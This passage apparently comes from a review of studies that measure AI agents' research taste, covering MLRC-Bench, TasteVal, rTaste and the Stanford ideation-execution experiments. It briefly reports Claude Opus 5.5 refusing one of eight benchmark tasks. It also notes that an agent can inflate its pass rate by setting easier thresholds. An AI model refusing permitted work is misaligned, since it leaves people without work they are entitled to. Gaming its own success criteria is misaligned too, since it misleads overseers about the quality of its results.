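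The inference is useful but imperfect, because an idea helps only if the agent can implement it. In a hypothetical example, an agent's own idea would gain 20 points if coded correctly, and the agent succeeds half the time, for an average gain of 10. An expert's idea would gain 60 points but is harder to code, and the agent succeeds one time in ten, for an average gain of 6. Supplying the expert's idea would therefore lower the agent's average score, even though that idea is worth three times as much when coded correctly.

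A later model might code its own idea correctly 90% of the time and the expert's 80% of the time. If its own ideas are no better than the earlier model's, it averages 18 with its own idea and 48 with the expert's. Both models had weak ideas, but the test could detect this only once the coding was good enough. So if an expert's idea doesn't raise an agent's score, that suggests the agent's implementation is weak, but it isn't evidence that its own ideas were good.

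### GPT-4o with human and AI ideas

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on MLRC-Bench in 2025. GPT-4o worked on the seven competitions with no supplied idea, with a human idea from leading papers or top entrants' reports, or with an AI idea. The AI ideas came from a separate agent built on o1, which reads the relevant literature in sequence before proposing an idea.

| Idea given to GPT-4o | Rainfall prediction | Making a model forget | Average of all seven tasks | Average without rainfall |
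|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | −18.0 | 5.4 | −1.6 |
| Human | 12.3 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| AI | 39.4 | 11.8 | 7.1 | 1.7 |

On average, GPT-4o did slightly worse with human ideas than with none. With them it scored only 3.5, on a scale where 100 marks the winning entry. Leading researchers had used the same ideas to get results at or near the top of the field, so GPT-4o's implementation must have been very weak. The Gemini agent, which used the same scaffold, also seems to have been weak at implementation. In its logs, it fixed only 17.2% of the errors that came up when it ran its code.

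The order of the three averages means much less. It depends on one task, rainfall prediction, where GPT-4o did well without a supplied idea and badly with a human one. Without that task, the average with human ideas is slightly higher than the other two.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often an agent, given a set number of attempts, closed at least 5% of the gap to the top human entry. By this measure supplied ideas clearly helped, and human ideas helped more than AI ones. The two findings are compatible because one large success on rainfall raises the average a lot but counts the same as any other success above the threshold. Together they suggest that models of that time were weak both at coming up with ideas and at implementing them. A better idea made a modest success more likely, but even the best ideas seldom led to a large one.

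### GPT-5 with the missing method described

Garikaparthi and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger model, GPT-5, and gave it a short description of the method they had deleted from each paper, without code or settings. None of the runs with this hint beat the supplied rival methods, although the deleted method had beaten them in the paper. They conclude that carrying out ideas was a bigger obstacle than coming up with them.

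One of the failures supports them well. The original paper took a system that learns to control the movements of simulated robots and improved it by training a second model to generate extra practice data. GPT-5's plan showed that it understood the idea, but its generator produced no data during the entire run. The system earned an average reward of 71, compared with 580 in GPT-5's unaided runs and about 4,100 in the paper. The hint had led the agent to abandon simple methods that partly worked and try a sophisticated one that it could not get running.

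The overall figures are less one-sided. With hints, GPT-5 averaged 0.53 of the paper's result, compared with 0.39 for the average unaided run. It reached 0.76 when only the best of three unaided runs counted, but the hinted runs had no such selection, so 0.39 is the fairer comparison. The share of subtasks completed also rose from 26.5% to 56.2%. On a task about splitting materials-science text into units for a language model, the result rose from an unaided average of 0.17 to 0.83 with hints. Two of the three unaided runs had produced no valid result, so luck may account for much of that increase. There were too few hinted runs to settle the matter, but they are consistent with GPT-5 having both problems.

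### How much detail a hint contains

In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) varied how detailed the hint was. They used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under three. In each of the 19 tasks, the agent starts from one record-holding script and tries to match the speed of the next record.

An agent could get no hint or any of three kinds: pseudocode (an outline of the changed program in steps close to real code), a description of the changes in ordinary language, and a short paper explaining them. The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovers, normalised so that the old record is 0 and the new one is 1.

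Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20% of the speedup on average. With hints, OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, did best. Across five scaffolds that organised the search differently, it recovered 40% to 43% with pseudocode, 16% to 26% with the plain description, and 12% to 25% with the short paper. Its highest average was 46%, in one of the scaffolds with all three hints, which together gave a nearly complete recipe.

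Hints more than doubled o3-mini's score, but most of the improvement came with the pseudocode, which does part of the programmer's work by turning the idea into steps. The plain description also contains the idea, and it helped little if at all. The gain is therefore better evidence of weak implementation than of weak planning. A study that gives only one kind of hint can't distinguish weak implementation from weak planning, and the more thorough the hint is, the more the study will exaggerate the value of the idea.

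Hints can also make agents perform worse. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs, whereas an agent without hints often left the code almost unchanged. With all three hints R1 recovered up to 41%, so a single hint probably gave too little guidance for a difficult change. By contrast, adding the plain description to the pseudocode lowered o3-mini's score in all five scaffolds, perhaps because it handled longer instructions badly. Both models also became slightly worse at reproducing one record when given documentation for an unfamiliar software tool that the record depended on.

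A supplied idea may conflict with an approach the agent already knows how to carry out. This could explain why GPT-4o's score on rainfall prediction fell from 47.5 unaided, probably using a familiar type of network, to 12.3 with the human idea. If so, supplying the idea changed both the quality of the idea and the difficulty of the coding, so the drop doesn't measure either one separately.

### Ideas that arrive during the work

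An agent may make better use of an idea if it already has working code. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a coding model that can request ideas from a second model. The coding model rarely did so in the first dozen steps, because it was still building a basic solution. After it submitted one, its requests increased sharply, and its scores rose soon afterwards. The pair did significantly better on MLE-bench than agents that only implemented solutions.

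The researchers then trained the small idea-giving model, which has 8 billion parameters, by rewarding ideas that worked when the other model ran them. Results improved by 11.5% relative to the same model without this training, and the small model became a better source of ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This suggests that the choice of approach had been limiting performance. The small model may also have learned which ideas the other model could carry out, a useful skill but a narrower one than recognising the best idea.

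Background knowledge seems to help less than a supplied idea. In one experiment on MLS-Bench, Lyu and colleagues gave agents the derivations and reasoning from the papers behind the human methods. The gains were small, and agents could improve as much by testing and revising their method once more. However, those papers explain the methods the agents have to beat and don't include a plan for beating them.

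Hints of the other kind describe the winning method, so they rely on a known outcome, which no real research plan can do. The human ideas given to GPT-4o had done well against many competitors, and every speedrun hint describes a change that set a record. An expert who plans a project on its first day has to choose among ideas that mostly haven't been tried, and some of those choices will fail. Any gain from these hints would therefore overstate how much an agent would gain from an expert's plan.

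## Tests that fix who writes the code and vary who designs the experiments

Two studies from October 2026 each have a single agent write all the code and vary who designs the experiments. For the TasteVal benchmark, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and human experts a fixed problem and let them learn from each experiment before designing the next. For rTaste, Kanke had models choose their own questions and commit to five experiments before seeing any results.

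### How TasteVal separates design from coding

Jaffe and Sherburn divide the work between two roles. The Researcher, either the model under test or a human expert, decides what to try and describes it in ordinary language. The Coder, which is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, writes the program, runs it on a single H100 processor and sends back a report. The Researcher never sees the code, and the Coder isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model.

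In a sample exchange, the task is to choose training text in nine languages. The Researcher first asks for a simple baseline in which each language gets an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens and the Coder takes documents in order without filtering them. Only about 12 million tokens of Zulu are available, so the Researcher tells the Coder to repeat them until the share is full. The Coder trains the model and reports its error in each language, and the Researcher must then interpret the results. If the error is high in Zulu, for example, the repeated text may have stopped helping or the text may have been poor, and a good second experiment would distinguish these explanations.

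Two more language models check that the Researcher and the Coder keep to their roles. One reads the Researcher's requests and rejects any that contain code or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other reads the Coder's reports and sends back any that suggest what to try next.

An attempt ends after 40 hours of processor use or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. Time the Researcher spends thinking while the processor is idle doesn't count towards the 40 hours. The Researcher sees scores on one set of data and picks a final submission, which is graded on a hidden test set. The eight tasks include choosing training text, training and fine-tuning language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that solutions don't appear online.

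The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. They had the same Coder and budgets as the models and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The expert baseline is the best human attempt at each task.

### The compute multiplier

*TastyBench*, a post from December 2025, had already described research taste as something that multiplies the efficiency of computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn turned this idea into a measurement:

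compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ GPU hours the model needs to reach the same score

Suppose the best expert finishes with a normalised score of 1 after 40 hours, and a model first reaches 1 after 20 hours. The model's compute multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. If the model reaches 1.5 by the end, that counts towards a separate measure, the final score, and doesn't change the multiplier.

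If the model does worse than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the model ends at 0.6 after 40 hours and the expert passed 0.6 after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. The average over tasks is a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 and 0.25 on two tasks average to 1. Multipliers often differ between tasks by a factor of ten or more, which makes the averages quite uncertain.

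A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same processor, which is different from needing half as many processors. Each TasteVal attempt runs one experiment at a time, so the Researcher can learn from each result before designing the next. A laboratory that doubles its processors can run more experiments at once, but it can't use the results of one to design another that is already running.

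The formula works poorly for models much weaker or stronger than the expert. All models that don't match the expert's first submission get the same multiplier, and a model that passes the expert's best score gets no credit for going further. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with a reference of about the same age (GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0) and convert the result into expert units. The figure for the newest models depends partly on an estimate of how Opus 5.0 compares with the experts.

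### Results and two rates of improvement

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, giving each model six attempts at each task. The table shows some of the results, with 95% intervals for the multipliers.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
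| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' computing time to reach the same score. The interval for its multiplier, 1.15 to 4.37, is wide but entirely above 1. The intervals for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra include 1, so those models may be no better than the best expert. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but its multiplier is almost the same, at 2.25, when everyone is scored on the other seven. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary and processor time.

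The leading models' compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Growth in the final score has not clearly accelerated, and its doubling time is 14.6 months (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8).

The two rates can differ this much because progress slows during a project. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.9 after 20 hours and 1 after 40. A model that needs 40 hours to reach 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.5, and a later model that reaches 1 in 40 hours has a multiplier of 1. The multiplier doubles, but the final score rises by only about 11%. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold and the final score by about 60%.

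The faster rate is relevant to how soon a laboratory with limited computing power will reach a given result, and Jaffe and Sherburn use it in forecasts of AI progress. It covers less than a year of models, so it is too early to say how long it will last. The slower rate is a better guide to how much the results themselves are improving.

### How the models and experts worked

The experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt and Opus 5.5 proposed about 24. Jaffe and Sherburn found that people usually changed one thing per experiment, whereas Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment. When Fable 5.1 cancelled an experiment, it was usually because the code was broken and seldom because the idea looked bad.

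The models were also worse at judging whether a gain was real. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. TasteVal probably doesn't penalise this weakness in experiment design heavily, because its designers chose tasks with little scoring noise. It could do more damage in research where chance affects results more.

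Newer models seem better at using a long time budget. GPT-5 improved its chosen submission after the 30th hour in 21% of runs, and Fable 5.1 did so in 43%. This is a change from 2024, when agents on RE-Bench mostly stopped improving early, though most Fable 5.1 runs still gained nothing in the last quarter of their time.

A model's measured taste also depends partly on how much it thinks. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.97 at the medium setting and 1.29 at the highest. In another version, Jaffe and Sherburn required the model to keep working during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model then often predicted results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment. It was about 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version at the highest setting, although the 95% interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes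 no improvement, and it cost 53% more.

### Whether the fixed Coder distorts the comparison

A Researcher who can't see the code may miss clues that a person working alone would notice. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder, so splitting the jobs doesn't seem to have hurt its performance. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often. The comparison covers only one model, and it doesn't test whether models from other companies would have done better with a Coder of their own.

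A fixed Coder also doesn't turn a description into the same program every time. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write many separate programs for the same idea, on 31 tasks in classifying rows of data. In a typical case, twelve programs that all followed the description scored between 86.25% and 87.5% on the same 160 test items, a difference of two items.

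Small differences like this matter when a researcher keeps whatever scored best. In one of their two setups, Ning and colleagues selected the best-looking idea and its best program. On new data, that program beat the starting method by 0.48 percentage points, while fresh programs for the same idea beat the starting method by only 0.10 points. Most of that difference came from a few tasks, and on the median task it was about 0.03 points. The study used simple models that train quickly, so the size of the effect may not carry over to TasteVal.

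The general problem still applies to TasteVal, because a Researcher usually sees one program per idea and has to judge the idea from it. A good idea may look bad because the Coder made an unlucky choice. Averaging over six attempts reduces the effect of luck on a model's overall result. The expert baseline, however, is the best of a few single attempts, so good luck probably raised it. This makes the models' lead over the experts somewhat more impressive.

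### When the scoring rule is hidden

Real research seldom provides a score within minutes. To test how much the models relied on such quick scores, Jaffe and Sherburn changed four of the tasks so that the Researcher no longer had the validation data, validation scores or scoring rule. It was told only that its final submission would be scored.

Hiding the score roughly halved both models' multipliers, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5, although neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks. The experts never attempted the tasks with the score hidden and would presumably have done worse too, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how Opus 5.0 would compare with experts under the same conditions.

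Both models sensibly built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly held out part of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Experiment design includes building a measure of progress, which the ordinary version of TasteVal mostly provides to the Researcher.

### Beating experts without inventing anything

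To see what kinds of ideas the successful submissions contained, Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model with web access sort 540 submissions into four groups. A "tuned" submission follows an existing recipe, a "composed" one combines published parts, a "modified" one changes the structure of at least one part, and an "invented" one includes a structural part that doesn't exist in the literature.

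None of the 540 was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. Most submissions with a multiplier above 0.5 were composed, and most of the weaker ones were tuned. The human experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so none of those were invented either.

This makes the absence of invention weak evidence that models lack something experts have. Doing well in 40 GPU hours may not require a new invention. But the absence of invention limits what the result for Opus 5.5 means, because the model beat experts at choosing and combining known methods. If later progress in AI depends on deeper ideas, efficiency on these tasks could keep rising without contributing much to that progress.

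Because TasteVal supplies the problem, none of these results concern direction choice, and researchers disagree about whether what remains deserves to be called taste.

### How rTaste lets the agent choose the question

Kanke also tests how agents choose research questions. An agent starts with a recent paper on language models and its code. It reads the paper, searches the literature and proposes five small experiments on questions it chooses. Kanke used seven papers that had appeared in August and September 2026, so there was little follow-up work for an agent to copy.

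The agent must write five experiment proposals, each with a hypothesis, a method that another programmer could follow, and one number that has to pass a stated threshold. It can't change the proposals once they are written. It then estimates the probability that each experiment will pass its threshold and ranks the five by how worthwhile they are.

A separate agent, either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, writes and runs the code for each experiment, using one processor for at most 45 minutes. This agent isn't given the ranking or the name of the model that made the proposal. Kanke then reruns the code on a new machine to check the result. Because every experiment is run and checked, the results show what an agent would have missed by following its own ranking.

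Six models took part, each both as a single researcher and as a team of copies with two proposers, a critic and a leader. One of the 84 sets of proposals failed because a provider refused the requests, which left 83 sets with 415 experiments in total. The coding agents completed 412 of the experiments.

### What the agents proposed

Three language models judged each completed experiment. Kanke counts an experiment as sound if it followed the proposal and produced valid evidence, as valuable if the judges gave it at least 2 out of 3 for research value, and as new if neither of two other model judges found close earlier work. Of the 415 experiments, 194 (47%) met all three criteria. The four larger models produced about three such experiments in every set of five, and the two smaller models produced about one.

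Most of the proposals stayed close to the original paper. About 66% built on it, 24% checked one of its claims and 5% opened a new direction. To see which ideas were obvious, Kanke asked the six models to list follow-up experiments after reading only the paper, and 44% of the proposals matched an experiment on those lists. On one paper about faster text generation, the four larger models all began with the same check of a mathematical argument in the appendix, whether they worked alone or in teams.

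Proposing a new experiment was also fairly easy, because the papers were only weeks old and few people had had time to publish follow-ups. Only 73 of the 194 good experiments also went beyond the paper with a non-obvious idea. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed about two thirds of all the experiments that went beyond the paper in this way, so the choice of model affects the kind of question as well as the quality.

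The smaller models were particularly weak at designing experiments. GPT-6 Luna's experiments were sound as often as GPT-6.1 Sol's, but they gave informative evidence about half as often (38% compared with 74%). The same agents wrote the code for both models, so the difference probably came from the proposals.

Teams averaged 0.71 more good experiments per set of five than single researchers, but this difference could be due to chance (95% interval −0.10 to 1.52). A set cost about $24 from a team and $15 from a single researcher.

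### How well the agents chose among their own experiments

After each set had run, the judges ranked its five experiments by research value. The agent's first choice was the judges' favourite in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. But Kanke found no evidence that the agent's ranking was better than taking the experiment it had written first. The difference was 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15.

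The agents tended to rank experiments in the order they had written them. In 47% of sets, their first choice was the first experiment they had written. They also tended to write the obvious ideas first. The first experiment they wrote matched a list of obvious follow-ups in 61% of sets, and the fifth did in 35%.

Kanke's comparison suggests that ranking ideas after listing them adds little, but it doesn't show that the agents can't choose. An agent that considers many ideas and writes down the best one first has already made a choice before it ranks anything. The ranking also had no consequences, since the agents knew that all five experiments would run. They might have thought harder if only one could.

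Kanke tested judgment separately by scoring the agents' forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for forecasts based only on how often experiments had passed on the other papers. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five proposals, did about as well as the agent that had searched the literature and read the code.

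Passing a threshold is a poor measure of whether an experiment was worth running. For one paper, four agents each proposed a test of the same hypothesis, and the judges read all four results as supporting it. Three of the agents had required a difference of at least 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 and failed. An agent can therefore raise its pass rate by setting easier thresholds, which is why Kanke had the judges assess the evidence separately.

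### The use of models as judges

No human proposed or judged any of the experiments in rTaste. Two of the three judges, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were also models being tested, and they wrote all the code. To check the judges, Kanke had another model insert a known defect into copies of ten experiments. The judges caught eight of the ten defects and raised no false alarms on the originals.

The graders agreed moderately well on research value but poorly on whether an experiment had followed its proposal. They judged 18% of the experiments coded by Opus 5.5 to be unsound, compared with 3% of those coded by GPT-6.1 Sol. Part of an experiment's grade therefore depended on which agent had written its code, even though both agents had the same instructions and limits.

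A more serious problem for the rankings is that the agents and the judges both favoured obvious follow-ups. The judges also gave higher ranks to experiments that had passed their thresholds. An agent that chose a safe, predictable experiment could therefore agree with the judges without finding the most useful question. The 38% agreement may overstate how well agents choose, and a panel of experienced researchers might rank the experiments quite differently.

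### Learning from results and choosing in advance

TasteVal lets an agent use earlier results to choose its next experiment, while rTaste requires it to make all its choices before seeing any results. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments in 40 GPU hours, or fewer than two GPU hours each, so a poor choice used little of the budget and its result could improve the next choice. A model could therefore do well on TasteVal by correcting its mistakes quickly and still be poor at choosing one experiment in advance.

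In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 TasteVal experiments. They measured the errors relative to how much scores usually changed from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.61, and chance would leave even a perfect forecaster with an error of at least 0.21. The best models had closed about half of this gap, and on the present trend models would not close 90% of it until October 2030. So the leading models probably beat the experts on TasteVal with only moderate foresight. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't measure how well the experts could predict the same results.

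TasteVal uses measured scores and a human baseline, so it is good evidence that models can match experts at experiment design on problems with a clear score. rTaste has neither, so although it can show that agents propose many reasonable experiments, it can't show whether they choose questions worse than people do. It also tests only part of direction choice, because Kanke had already chosen the papers and limited every experiment to 45 minutes.

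Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, come closer to comparing the choice of question with the design of a study. They asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, and graders compared the proposals with shortened versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading researcher in the field. The graders didn't know which were which, and they judged the design and the importance of the question separately. Almost all the leading models released in 2026 beat Snyder's papers on design, but most did not beat them on the importance of the question. However, the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better, so it isn't clear what a model would have to do to win. The graders also saw only written proposals, and an idea that reads well may turn out badly when someone carries it out.

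## Studies that carried out ideas proposed by language models

A group at Stanford University ran two studies to test how well written research proposals work in practice. In the first, experts rated ideas from a language model and from human researchers. In the second, other researchers turned a sample of those ideas into finished projects. The group set the topics, so the studies mostly measure how well the model and the humans chose approaches and designed experiments, although each proposal also named its own problem within a topic.

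### How experts rated the written ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) limited the comparison to prompting research, which tries to improve a language model's results by changing the text it receives. Such projects need little computing power, so other people could carry them out later. The seven topics included mathematics, coding, factual accuracy and social bias.

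Forty-nine researchers were each paid $300 to write one idea, and the five with the best-rated ideas each received another $1,000. Each researcher chose a topic, and a language model generated an idea on the same topic, so that neither side could gain by picking more exciting topics.

The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It searched for related papers and then wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. To find the best, the same model compared full proposals in pairs. When Si and colleagues tested this method on real conference submissions, it picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4% of the time. The comparisons followed the format of a Swiss tournament, in which each proposal was paired with others that had a similar record and got a point for every win. The top proposals formed one group of 49. Si chose a second group of 49 by hand from the same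 pool, and 17 ideas were in both groups.

A language model then rewrote both the human and the model-written proposals in the same style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the two kinds apart were right half the time, no better than guessing. Seventy-nine researchers then reviewed the proposals without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the model's top-ranked ideas averaged 5.62 for novelty and the human ideas averaged 4.86, a statistically significant difference. The hand-picked model ideas averaged 5.78. Overall ratings were closer, averaging 4.83 for the top-ranked model ideas, 5.32 for the hand-picked ones and 4.69 for the human ideas. None of these overall differences was significant when each idea counted once.

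The human ideas were probably typical work rather than the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split them into two halves and checked whether both halves rated the same ideas best and worst. Agreement was 56.1%, compared with 50% expected by chance and 71.9% for reviews of finished conference papers.

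Reviewers' overall ratings correlated strongly with their ratings for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but only weakly with their ratings for feasibility (0.10). A proposal could therefore score well even if reviewers doubted it was feasible.

Novelty is also hard to judge from memory. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for earlier work that resembled 50 model-written research documents. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it, without naming the source. The figure covers only model-written documents, so it doesn't show whether human proposals would do better. It does suggest that reviewers who aren't looking for a source will sometimes credit a model with someone else's idea.

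### What 100 hours of work did to the ratings

Si and colleagues had also tried having an agent carry out the ideas. Its code ran, but it often skipped or changed steps in the methods, so its results were misleading. For the second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang instead recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea. Of the 43 ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, and 58 reviewers rated the papers blind. Having skilled people write the code largely removes the problem that made hints hard to interpret in tests of agents.

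The table shows the average ratings of the same ideas before and after.

| Rating (1 to 10) | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, as finished projects | Model ideas, as proposals | Model ideas, as finished projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

An idea's ideation–execution gap is the change in its rating between the written proposal and the finished project. The overall rating fell by 1.98 points for model ideas and 0.63 for human ideas. Ratings fell significantly more for model ideas on all four measures.

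Finished projects based on the model's ideas scored lower on average than those based on human ideas, but the difference is not significant when each idea counts once. The study therefore gives strong evidence that the model's ideas lost their lead, but only weak evidence that they ended up worse. Scores in the two groups overlapped a good deal. Among eight projects that the team picked at random as examples, the three based on human ideas scored 3.0, 4.0 and 5.3 overall, and the five based on model ideas scored between 2.3 and 5.0.

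Neither group did well in absolute terms. On the reviewers' form, a 4 meant a major conference would reject the paper, and a 6 meant it was just good enough to accept. Most ideas fail, including those of experts, and the reviewers of the proposals had been too optimistic about the model's ideas in particular.

### One idea from proposal to paper

One of the model's ideas, Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting, aimed to make a language model's answers fit the culture of the people it was addressing. The proposal included a study in which cultural experts and native speakers of several languages would rate the answers. This study was a major reason for the idea's high excitement scores. One reviewer wrote that the analysis with native speakers "could be a major contribution".

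The researcher who received the idea had about three months for the project and no cheap way to recruit the people needed to rate the answers, so a language model rated them instead. The researcher also dropped two of the proposed datasets, which couldn't be used to test the idea because they contained no information about the speakers' social background. A reviewer of the finished paper objected that without human ratings it was hard to know whether the answers had really improved.

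Reviewers had given the proposal credit for an experiment that was unlikely from the start to happen. The instructions asked both the model and the human writers for ideas that someone could complete within three months, and the human writers kept to this limit better. Exceeding the limit is a weakness in experiment design that reviewers could have noticed in the proposal, but they gave feasibility little weight.

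Other ideas from language models failed for simpler reasons. One, Empathetic Cascading Networks, worked about as well as a plain instruction to be empathetic. Another relied on a dataset that did not exist.

### Other explanations for the drop

The researchers who carried out the ideas might have made them worse by changing them. They made about as many changes to the human ideas (2.9 on average) as to the model ideas (3.1), and all the changes were to details of the experiments, such as using newer models, larger samples or an extra baseline. The most harmful change was probably dropping human ratings, which they did for six model ideas and no human ones. Leaving out those six makes little difference to the result, as the remaining model ideas still fell by 2.01 points overall.

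The researchers may also have carried out the model's ideas less well than the human ones. Ideas were assigned at random, so it is unlikely that the better researchers all received human ideas, though with only 43 people some imbalance could remain. Nobody worked on their own idea, so the human ideas did not benefit from being carried out by the people who proposed them. Vague proposals may have been harder to carry out well, and reviewers in the first study had often complained that the model's proposals were vague. But writing a clear plan is part of a researcher's job, so this effect arguably belongs in the measurement.

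The second group of reviewers, who read the papers, was clearly stricter in some ways. They could see the results and noticed missing baselines, poor metrics and high costs, whereas reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work and scored it accordingly. If this only lowered scores in general, it would have affected human and model ideas alike. The fall of 0.63 points for human ideas is a reasonable estimate of that general effect, which leaves about 1.35 points specific to the model's ideas. Human ideas didn't fall at all on excitement or effectiveness, while model ideas lost almost two points.

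Regression to the mean could explain part of the drop in the model ideas' scores. Pupils chosen for having the highest marks on one test usually average lower on the next, because some of them were lucky the first time. The same would happen here if the 24 model ideas were ones that reviewers had happened to overrate. As proposals, their overall scores averaged 5.4, compared with 4.83 and 5.32 for the two full groups of model ideas. Even if their whole advantage over the lower group was luck, regression would explain only about 0.6 of the 1.98-point drop. The human ideas averaged 4.6 as proposals, close to the 4.69 average for all 49, so regression should not have lowered their scores.

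Luck could also have affected the ratings earlier, when the model chose a few proposals from a large pool. An idea may win a tournament judged on text because it reads well, and reviewers may like it for the same reason. This effect was probably small for the top-ranked ideas, because the model's ranking method agreed with the human reviewers only 53.3% of the time. It may have been larger for the hand-picked ideas, because an expert chose them by reading them, much as the reviewers would.

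None of these factors seems enough to explain the difference between the groups. The simplest remaining explanation is that the model's ideas looked better as written proposals than they actually were.

### How little a written proposal reveals

Experts' overall ratings of the proposals had almost no correlation with the ratings of the finished projects, at −0.09 for model ideas and 0.16 for human ones. These figures are imprecise because there were so few ideas, but they give no evidence that experts could predict which ideas within either group would lead to the best projects.

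Language models have similar trouble judging research ideas. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked 12 leading models to judge research proposals reconstructed from manuscripts whose soundness human reviewers had rated. With an ordinary prompt, the models rated 74% of the unsound proposals as sound. A harsher prompt cut this to 19.9%, but the models then recognised only 36.1% of the sound ones. Li and Chen's *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports a smaller blind test, in which a judge compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of the same ideas. The judge preferred the rewrite in ten cases, and access to the literature didn't prevent this.

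High novelty ratings may even be a bad sign. *HindSight* (2026) compared model-written ideas with research that appeared later and found that ideas that a model judge rated as more novel were less likely to match that research (a correlation of −0.29). An idea ahead of its time would also fail to match, so this measure somewhat undervalues original ideas.

A cleaner test uses ideas that are either true or false. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) had models make claims about two public tables of results from thousands of small training experiments. A typical claim is that replacing one part of a network helps more when a certain other part is present. A program can check this against the table. Yang and Shi then had an optimiser rewrite the idea-generating scaffold to raise a judge model's ratings of novelty and quality.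 The ratings rose for all three models, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%.

That result comes from a single run of the optimiser, so the size of the fall may not be typical. Selection by a model can also help. On one of the tables, 83% of Claude Sonnet's claims were true when it drafted 30 and chose ten in a separate step, compared with 79% when it wrote ten directly. The rule had been to choose claims that Sonnet believed and other models would doubt, and the scaffold came from an optimiser that had rewarded true but surprising claims. The selection criterion seems to matter more than whether a model applies it.

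### The limits of the two Stanford studies

All the ideas in the two studies concerned prompting, where new tricks are easy to think of but their success is hard to predict. Models may do better or worse in areas where theory or past results give more guidance. The projects also had to be cheap and short, which excludes most of the research that makes new language models better.

The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released in June 2024, running in one scaffold. The result is therefore good evidence about that model in that scaffold, but much weaker evidence about models of late 2026, which are far better at most other tasks.

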